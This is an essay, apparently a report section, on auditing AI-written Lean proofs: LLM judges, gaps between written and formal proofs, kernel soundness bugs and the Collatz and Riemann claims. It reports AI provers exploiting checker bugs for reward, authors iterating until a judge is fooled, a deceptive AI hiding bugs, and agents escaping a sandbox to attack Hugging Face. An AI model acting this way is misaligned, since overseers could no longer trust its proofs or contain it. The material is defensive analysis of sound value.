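The agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so its vote added little. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers approved the translation that misused `HasSum`, and only a later check in Lean exposed the error. Correlated errors can also reduce a larger panel to the equivalent of a few independent votes, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates. Weaker judges may hardly agree at all. In *FormalScience* (2026), the verdicts of two models had a correlation of only about 0.3, mainly because one was much stricter than the other.

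AI judges also raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for particular kinds of fault in 92 problems, it found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that, among 50 cases checked by hand, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had objected to logically equivalent rewordings and had missed six subtle faults, such as the replacement of one property by another.

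False alarms become a bigger problem as translators improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The proportion of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the ones it rejects are actually wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that figure falls to 8%, and a human auditor who follows up every rejection will spend most of their time on correct translations.

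These measurements come from translators that weren't trying to fool the judge. If a judge accepts one unfaithful statement in ten, and its mistakes are independent, an author who submits twenty different unfaithful statements has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. *FaithSieve* revises a statement until its score is high enough, which is reasonable for repairing honest errors. With an untrusted author, the same loop would select for statements that fool the judge. The author should therefore not see the judge's scores, and a high score should never replace any step of the audit.

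It is much safer to ask an AI judge for an objection that Lean can check than for a grade. GPT-5.2 once gave two identical translations grades of 10 and 2. For nine pairs of translations that it graded differently, Lean proved the two statements equivalent. Its explanations were also sometimes wrong, and Lean refuted four of them. By contrast, when Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed rejected translations with access to Lean, it found two faults that the human majority had missed. One statement was false because it lacked the condition that a is at most b. The other required a group to match a structure that no group can match. Lean confirmed both faults, so the researchers did not have to trust the judge.

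## When the written explanation claims more than the proof

An AI system that delivers a formal proof usually includes a written explanation, and people mostly read, quote and act on the explanation. It gives reasons why the theorem is true, states intermediate results that readers may want to use elsewhere, and often opens with a summary of what the result means. The kernel doesn't check the explanation. Once an auditor has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim, the kernel's check supports only the sentence that states the theorem.

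Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two jobs that are both called autoformalization. In the easier one, people already have a correct formal statement, and the AI system only has to turn a written proof into some Lean proof that compiles. The other, much harder job is to translate every definition, lemma and argument in a text so that the Lean version keeps its meaning. People tend to take success at the easier job as evidence that the written proof is correct, but the written proof may still be wrong.

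### A wrong argument with a valid Lean proof

Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this argument for it: the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1.

Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, p(x) is 1 but (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), with the double root at 1. This is a square multiplied by a number that can't be negative when x ≥ −1.

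When Bastounis and colleagues asked for this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model found the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. One such proof is:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h₁ : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h₁]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

Lean accepts this, and the theorem is true. But anyone who saw the original argument next to a note that Lean had verified the proof would reasonably assume that the argument was sound. Lean's result doesn't show that the argument changed during formalization.

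This happens because the prover revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and it isn't rewarded for keeping the original reasoning. If the argument depends on a false step, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the prover can succeed only by finding a different proof.

A correct written argument can also differ from the Lean proof. In another test, the theorem was that tr(A²) ≥ 0 for a real symmetric matrix A, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The written proof switched to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped this step and used the symmetry of A to write tr(A²) as a sum of squares. Both proofs are valid, but Lean did not check the written one.

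### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The most prominent case so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0,

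where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, which means that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

According to the main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that sets a resting fluid in motion so that its speed becomes unbounded at time 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time.

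One can choose any incompressible flow and any pressure, add up the left side of the first equation, and define the force f as the total. The equations then hold automatically. The hard part is keeping f smooth, because the terms on the left become infinite near the singularity and have to cancel almost perfectly. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin column. Pulses placed around it cancel what would otherwise make the force infinite.

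About 10,000 AI agents found the written proof in roughly 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura said that members of the Lean community had run the formal proof through checkers they wrote themselves, and that it had passed.

People still disagreed about whether OpenAI had answered the prize question. The official problem offers four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Under statements A and B, a smooth solution always exists when there is no outside force. Under C and D, no such solution exists for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. A singularity that needs a force is enough under this wording, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta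 Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). But proving C leaves A open, since a fluid with no force acting on it might still stay smooth for ever.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the force as the central issue, and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how strong the company thinks its case is. This inference is weak because nobody could have collected the money in September. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow no direct submissions and require at least two years to pass after publication.

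A proof assistant cannot determine which question people care about. The September theorem does not show that an undisturbed fluid can reach infinite speed, though a reader who sees that AI has solved Navier–Stokes might conclude that it does. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed this stronger result on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

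OpenAI's summary of its Lean results leaves out details of even the paper's main theorem. The public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the theorem for unbounded space as showing that smooth starting conditions and a smooth force exist for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. In the paper, the fluid also starts from rest, moves only inside a fixed region and speeds up without limit. Anyone who needs one of these details can check whether it appears in the Lean statements.

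### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that some intermediate results differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which limits how large a function called N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Here F is a function with average zero on a torus (a square whose opposite edges join up), and N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F.

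Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions, with constants C and K that may depend on m but not on F, are:

- OpenAI's paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- the closest Lean theorem: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion. The difference comes from how each proof sums a Fourier series, which expresses a function as a sum of waves. Undoing N can magnify a wave of frequency k by roughly |k|. Controlling four extra derivatives shrinks the wave by a factor of |k|⁴, which leaves terms of about |k|⁻³. In two dimensions these have a finite sum, so four derivatives are enough for the paper's argument. The Lean proof instead sums terms of about |k|⁻⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

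Lean therefore hasn't verified the lemma as printed. This could mislead someone who takes the lemma from the paper and applies it where only m + 4 derivatives are controlled, believing that Lean has checked it. The mismatch doesn't undermine the main theorem, which the formal proof establishes with five derivatives. It is also little reason to doubt the lemma itself, whose written argument is short and easy to follow. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

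Their other example is a bound on a pressure term, which OpenAI uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how far apart the solutions are, while the Lean bound also involves their rates of change. The Lean proof uses a different argument, which avoids a theorem the paper cites. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it covers every moment, while the paper's bound allows rare exceptions. The repository also contains a similar bound that the main proof apparently never uses, so finding a theorem in the code that resembles the paper's doesn't show that the main proof relies on it.

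GPT-6 Astra helped find both mismatches. Each answer took just over three minutes, although the suspect lemma or equation was already named in the question. Confirming the answers by hand was slow and delicate.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a correct formal proof is no evidence that the written one is correct, which goes a little too far. Where a lemma in the paper matches a Lean theorem, Lean has checked that lemma, and it also helps to know that the argument's conclusion is true. Scholze gained confidence in his manuscript because he watched people formalize it line by line. When AI agents have written and translated a proof, somebody has to compare the written and formal versions afterwards.

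### Headlines about many results at once

The gap between prose and proof can be wider when a headline claim covers a whole collection. Meta announced that ATLAS, its textbook project, had produced some 45,000 verified Lean declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the Lean translations kept the textbooks' meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results with proofs were exactly those that Mathlib already had. These comments come from a discussion thread and are not a systematic audit, but they bear directly on what "verified" seemed to mean.

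In October 2026, OpenAI released its own collection of solutions to 372 open problems. According to Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje*, OpenAI had learned from the criticism over Navier–Stokes, so it prepared the results with independent experts and published them on GitHub with Lean formalizations. That account doesn't establish which results have Lean proofs or which checks the experts ran. Anyone who wants to use one of the results has to find out whether it has a formal proof and, if so, read the formal statement.

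A formal proof can also give authors a reason to spend less time on the explanation. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had Lean-verified proofs of all three results they made public in September, but apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

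With OpenAI's next big claim, outside physicists checked the formal statement before the company published its written proof, which is a better order of work. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that particle physicists already use. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, but they could vouch for the theorem because their judgement rested on the formal statement. The result does not help with the other half of the problem, which asks whether the theory predicts massless particles.

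### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that a perfect translator of mathematical prose is impossible, because resolving the ambiguities in such prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case.

The argument starts with an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook's author picks one polynomial p and defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

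The algebra is trivial, but m may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. Lean's function for the smallest element returns 0 when a set of natural numbers is empty. A careless translation would therefore set r to 1, and Lean would accept the remark. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark, so the translator has to determine whether m exists.

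Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial when k is at least 9. Earlier work in logic shows how to build, for any program, a polynomial in nine unknowns that has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when the program runs for ever on at least one input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem for any single input could not decide this, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" can make the problem arbitrarily hard, which is why they informally describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

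The result applies to a translator that is never wrong and always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a correct report that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may return "I don't know". The result also concerns the worst case. Engineers prove that particular programs halt despite the halting problem, and few textbooks define numbers in this way.

Most of the difficulty in the example also lies in proving that m exists, rather than in translation. A translator could write "if m exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" without proving that it does. This changes the original remark, which assumed that m exists, but the reader can see the change and ask for the missing proof. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect automatic translator for all of mathematics, but it does not show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary texts. The relevant evidence for that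 is measurements such as those by Zhang and colleagues.

### Marking the explanation

A reader can still make good use of an AI system's explanation by treating only the audited formal statement as established, and marking every other sentence before relying on it:

- **Proved** means that a named Lean theorem makes the same claim and someone has compared the two.
- **Assumed** means that the claim is a hypothesis, an extra axiom or a choice about how to model the world.
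- **Unproved** covers everything else, including most sentences that explain why something is true. An unproved sentence may well be correct.

Some claims about OpenAI's September result would come out like this:

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For some smooth starting conditions and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time | Proved | OpenAI's repository contains a Lean proof of it |
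| A fluid is continuous at every scale | Assumed | The equations require this, but real fluids consist of molecules |
| Four extra derivatives are enough in Lemma 8.6 | Unproved | The closest Lean theorem uses five |
| A fluid with no outside force can reach infinite speed | Unproved | The theorem needs a force |
| The result answers the prize question | Unproved | People have to compare the theorem with the official wording |

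An AI system can do a first pass at marking which sentences in the written explanation are proved, as long as it has to name a Lean theorem for each one. A person can then look up the theorem, and any sentence without a named theorem counts as unproved.

If people intend to rely on a lemma, they should ask for it as a separate formal statement and fix the wording before the search begins. For the wrong argument about x³ − x² − x + 1, the request would be:

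```
theorem factorization (x : ℝ) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2
```

This has no proof, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The prover can no longer silently repair the mistake, as it could when the factorization was only a step toward a true theorem. For Lemma 8.6, the prover would be asked to prove the bound with m + 4 derivatives. If it could prove the bound only with m + 5, OpenAI could change the paper to match or mark the stronger bound as unproved.

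Readers could also discard the original explanation and have an AI system write a new one from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that this only reverses the translation, because someone still has to check the new prose against the code. But the AI system would at least start from a valid argument.

Most of the oracle's two hundred pages would start out unproved. Suppose they include the theorem about the spending monitor, followed by the sentence "The agent cannot cause financial damage, because every purchase goes through the monitor." The theorem shows only that the recorded total stays within the budget. The claim that every purchase goes through the monitor is an assumption about how engineers install it, and the claim about financial damage is unproved. An engineer who trusted the sentence might never check whether the agent had another way to pay.

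## Guarding against faults in the checker

A sentence marked as proved is only as reliable as the program that checked the proof. Some proof-checking kernels have had soundness bugs, and one such bug can be enough to prove any statement, even a false one. How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof.

### Mistakes and attacks

When a proof's author is honest, a successful compile is strong evidence that the proof is correct. The known faults lie in obscure parts of Lean's language, and an accidental error would have to trigger one of them and also happen to produce the theorem the author wanted. According to the release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), three recently discovered faults matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for people who compile only their own code.

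Someone who wants a false theorem to pass will look for obscure faults in the checker. An AI prover may do the same without intending to deceive anyone, because exploiting a fault can earn its reward more easily than proving a hard theorem. After a false proof passed Lean's kernel in July 2026, Leonardo de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening," and added that AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs (Openwall, 2026).

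A successful compile is much weaker evidence when the proof's author is malicious. Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics and other programs in the same process as the kernel. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way for such a program to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean 4.32.1 fixed the fault. Lean's developers point out that a malicious program running beside the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new ability. Openwall compares the danger to an attack on a software supply chain. A project that imports a malicious library runs the library's code during the build and may inherit its false theorems.

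An author can also mislead readers without exploiting any bug. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file that makes the plus sign mean multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The file compiles and passes an extra checking tool, its list of axioms looks normal, and Lean prints the theorem exactly as written. The proof is valid because the theorem actually states that 1 × 0 = 0.

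### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

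Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of False. In his account of the incident, which skybrian excerpted as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura says his team pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

The fault was in how the kernel handled definitions of new data types. When one data type appears inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition, and some inputs dropped out of it before they were type-checked. The fix was to check those inputs. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, meaning that the rules of Lean's logic were sound but the program didn't fully enforce them.

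Nanoda did check those inputs, but it lacked a check on a name in another kind of expression. The Collatz proof exploited both this unrelated fault and the one in Lean. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had only just become available.

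Comparator did not stop this proof either. It relies on a kernel to check the proof itself, and according to the notes for Lean 4.32.2, the bug could be exploited even when people used Comparator.

### Other faults that summer

The search for faults continued after the Collatz one was found. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related parts of Lean. Lean's developers classify five of them as repairs to soundness faults, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Two of those five faults could have led Comparator to accept a false theorem when it used Lean's kernel alone.

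Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. Version 4.33.1 fixed them on 21 August, and version 4.34.0 included the fixes in September. One fault involved the results of equality checks between expressions, which the kernel saves to avoid repeating work. If the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it also treated A as equal to C, even if a direct comparison of A and C would have failed. This inference is mathematically correct, but it meant that the kernel could reject an equality and later accept it, and a crafted proof could exploit the inconsistency.

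| Date of fix | What Lean failed to do | Repair | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Check one kind of definition for undeclared variables | Make the check it already made for other definitions | Comparator users were safe |
| 28 July | Check some inputs to data type definitions (Collatz) | Check their types | Nanoda made this check, but Lean4Lean did not |
| 21 August | Answer the same equality question consistently | Save answers only for the exact pair compared | Nanoda rejected both known false proofs |
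| 21 August | Reject an expression when it couldn't tell whether it was a proposition | Require a definite answer | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Keep an accurate count of the references to an object in memory | Freeze the object when the count reaches its limit | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, rather than in the kernel's logic. Lean also began to require a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could lead to unsound results. The trusted base for a Lean proof had therefore included a library that few mathematicians would have thought to ask about.

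Lean is not the only proof assistant with this problem. A researcher using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

Lean's recommended procedure separates running the author's code from judging the proof. A careful version goes like this:

1. The auditor puts the audited statement in a trusted file that the author can't change, and lists the permitted axioms.
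2. The auditor builds the submission on an isolated machine, with no network connection and no access to the checkers. This is the only step that runs the author's code.
3. An export tool writes out the finished definitions, theorems and proof terms as inert data. The tactics are gone, so nothing in the export can run.
4. Comparator confirms that the exported theorem, including every definition it depends on, matches the trusted file, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
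5. A fresh copy of Lean's kernel, running in its own process, checks every exported declaration from the beginning. At least one independent checker then does the same.

The auditor has to update every checker before starting. Updating would have stopped the Collatz proof, since the fixed version of nanoda was already available. Once developers publish a repair, anyone can read what the old version failed to check, so an outdated checker may be easier to fool than one whose faults nobody has found.

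Each step guards against something different. Comparison with the trusted file catches Rute's altered plus sign, because addition has its usual meaning there. Hulin's attack needed a program running beside the kernel, and exported data can't run one. The list of permitted axioms would have stopped a trick by the security company Trail of Bits, whose *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short Lean file that appears to prove the theorem. The file uses the usual three axioms and a fourth from `native_decide`, one of the tactics that rely on a compiled program. Using this tactic means trusting Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, so an auditor should normally reject any proof that depends on the compiler.

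An isolated build may not be secure if the machine has even limited internet access. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) recount how OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through a service for downloading software packages, which gave the environment limited internet access. An auditor can avoid this weakness by downloading Mathlib in advance and then disconnecting the machine.

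Replaying the proof takes little time by comparison. According to late November 2026 estimates from Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, Lean's kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and another checker, nanoda, needs about 16. The fastest checker took about a minute.

### Why failure rates don't multiply

Requiring two checkers to accept a proof gives much less protection when the author can run both privately and submit only what passes. Suppose each checker accepts one flawed proof in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, so both accept only one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an AI system that tries three million flawed proofs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that both accept. The auditor sees a single proof with two approvals and doesn't know how many attempts came before it.

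Even this calculation is too generous, because a kernel doesn't make random mistakes. It gives the same answer every time it checks the same proof under the same conditions. What matters is whether it contains a fault that the author can find. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this for each of two checkers. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that both have one is 4%. But if a fault in one makes a fault in the other 60% likely, the figure is 12%. (Both figures assume that an author who knows a fault in each can write one proof that exploits both.)

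Different checkers do share faults. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the Collatz fault because its code for handling data types was translated from the official kernel's. Nanoda's programmer wrote separate code in a different language, yet one of Selsam's false proofs passed both nanoda and Lean's kernel. Programmers working separately can misread the same subtle rule or take the same shortcut.

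The Kernel Arena ran 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program, on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and none accepted more than six proofs, yet six of the nine checkers accepted the same one. This would be very unlikely if their errors were independent. Part of the explanation is that some of the six checkers are closely related versions of one another and some invalid proofs are harder to recognise, and an auditor choosing a second checker faces both problems.

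The Collatz proof fooled both kernels by exploiting two unrelated bugs, so it didn't depend on shared code or a shared misunderstanding. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the attack needed both bugs. This does make an attack harder, but finding one bug doesn't make the other any rarer. A proof's author can search for them one at a time, so a second checker adds the work of a second search, which may not be much for an AI system with a large computing budget. An additional checker helps most if it uses different code, a different language and different libraries, and if the author doesn't know which checker the auditor will use.

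### Proofs about checkers

Since a checker is a program, people can try to prove that it works. Kang and Kim distinguish proving that the checker is sound, meaning it accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its theory, from proving that the theory is consistent, meaning its rules never lead to a contradiction. Neither implies the other. In the Collatz case, the fault was in the checker, but a checker that followed the rules perfectly would also accept false theorems if its theory were inconsistent.

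Lean4Lean aims at both. Its developers have written a formal description of Lean's type theory in Lean, proved some theorems about it, and proved that parts of the checker follow it. The work has uncovered a soundness bug but is still incomplete. Mathematicians have argued on paper that Lean's rules are sound by interpreting them in set theory, but *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, 2026) reports that nobody had formalized that argument by January 2026. In the arena, Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but it also rejected seven valid ones, including a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Rejecting a valid proof wastes an auditor's time but doesn't let a false theorem through.

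The developers of the MetaRocq project described the core of Rocq's theory inside Rocq, wrote a checker for it, and proved that the checker accepts exactly the terms that the rules allow. The proof assumes that every calculation in the theory eventually stops, which is strong enough to imply that the theory is consistent. It also leaves out some features of the full language.

Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, can decline a proof that uses something they don't support. Each declined three of the arena's invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones, and neither gave a wrong answer. Both could check all of Mathlib. An auditor can sensibly accept these refusals, because a checker that declines unusual constructions gives an attacker fewer places to look for faults. These results don't prove that the checkers are sound. Soundness is a claim about every possible input, and Kang and Kim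 stress that no finite list of tests can establish such a claim.

A proof about a checker's source code also does not cover the software that runs it. A checker written in Lean normally uses Lean's runtime, so the memory fault that Selsam reported could have undermined a checker whose code was perfect. An existing kernel also has to check the proof about the new one, and a fault in that kernel could let a wrong proof through. But the people who verify checkers are honest authors, who are unlikely to exploit such a fault by accident, and they can also run the proof through several kernels.

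### What no checker can certify about itself

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Lean's type theory contains enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

Suppose that someone used Lean to prove that an ideal Lean checker, one that accepts every valid proof and nothing else, never accepts a proof of False. If a valid proof of False existed, the checker would accept it. It would follow that no such proof exists, which is the same as saying that Lean's theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem a consistent theory can't prove this about itself, so the supposed proof would show that Lean's theory is inconsistent. (It would be no comfort anyway, because an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency.)

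A verified checker can have only a conditional guarantee. Lean can be used to prove that a checker follows Lean's rules, which means the checker never accepts a proof of False if those rules are consistent. Proving that the rules are consistent requires a stronger theory. Logicians have shown that Lean's theory is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when it also assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist. The consistency of that extended set theory is itself an assumption, and proving it requires an even stronger theory.

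Kang and Kim argue that this is still a good exchange. Every new program needs its own safety claim, while a single assumption of consistency supports every proof in the theory, and mathematicians have had a long time to look for a contradiction. Consistency is also enough to ensure that many proved safety claims are true. If the theorem that the spending monitor never exceeds its budget were false, some list of requests would take the total over the limit. Lean could work through that list and prove that the total was too high. The theorem and its negation would then both have proofs, which is impossible in a consistent theory. The same argument works for any claim that a program never does some forbidden thing, provided that a finite calculation can confirm a violation.

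The researchers with the oracle's answer are unlikely to be misled by a contradiction hidden in the foundations of mathematics. The program is much more likely to be missing a check, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent people from finding and fixing that.

### Two readings of the record

Judging by the faults repaired in Lean over the summer, people may have trusted kernels too much. De Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026), a talk from January, described Lean as having a small trusted kernel and proofs that others can export and check. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers repaired at least eight soundness faults. AI models found several of them in code that experts had been reading for years. Nobody knows how many remain. A second kernel had also accepted two of the false proofs that these faults allowed.

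These events can also be read as the system working as its designers intended. Outsiders could inspect the code and reported what they found. The developers fixed the Collatz fault within an hour of the report, then added defensive checks that went beyond the known faults. The Kernel Arena now lets the author of any new checker test it on a large collection of invalid proofs. The August faults required a deliberately constructed input, and Lean's release notes don't report that any of these bugs had produced a false theorem in ordinary mathematics.

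The second reading is better for proofs by honest authors, but for untrusted authors it leaves out the time before anyone reports a fault. The repair took an hour, but it began only after the false disproof had been public for three days. A claim to have settled the Collatz conjecture attracts suspicious experts, whereas a dull lemma about an AI system's access permissions might go unread for years. The record also includes only faults that somebody chose to disclose, and a deceptive AI system that found one would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

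The researchers can allow for this by keeping the exported proof and replaying it whenever a checker receives a soundness fix, which takes a few minutes or hours of computing. They could also give a different AI system at least as much computing power as the prover had and ask it to find a proof of False that their chosen checkers accept. If it succeeds, they should treat the oracle's theorem as unproved until the developers have repaired the fault and the proof has passed again. If it fails, they have some evidence that the prover could not have done it either, but only to the extent that the two systems are equally good at finding bugs. It also makes sense to wait before acting on the theorem if the action would be hard to undo, because other people may discover a fault that a false proof relies on, while a valid proof will still pass after any faults are fixed.

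## All the checks on one case: the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The note linked to an archive of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code, but contained no proof that a mathematician could read. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the archive contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

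The argument could hardly have persuaded anyone, because nobody, including Alpöge, had followed all of it. He had chosen the approach, and by his account Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to Hindustan Times, he concedes in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". He also claimed to have a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, said that this length surprised him more than the claim of a proof. A few days later, according to Business Standard, Alpöge said that the number had been a joke and that he hadn't wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to the problem.

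Any confidence in the result therefore had to come from checking the code. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard had published a post called "...and the proof is checked in Lean", with four questions to ask about any Lean code written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
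3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard pointed out that nobody had yet run all these tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October. Volunteers ran most of the tests on the Riemann Hypothesis proof in two days.

### Does the formal statement match the hypothesis?

The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns a complex number. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and there is exactly one way to extend it to every other s except 1 while keeping it differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

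These zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can be from the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,627. Without counting the primes, the Riemann Hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 550.

Alpöge's main theorem uses the definition that was already in Mathlib:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
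  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement would be false if it included the negative even integers, because zeta is zero at −2, whose real part isn't 1/2. Zeta is undefined at 1, but Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there, and the condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the theorem.

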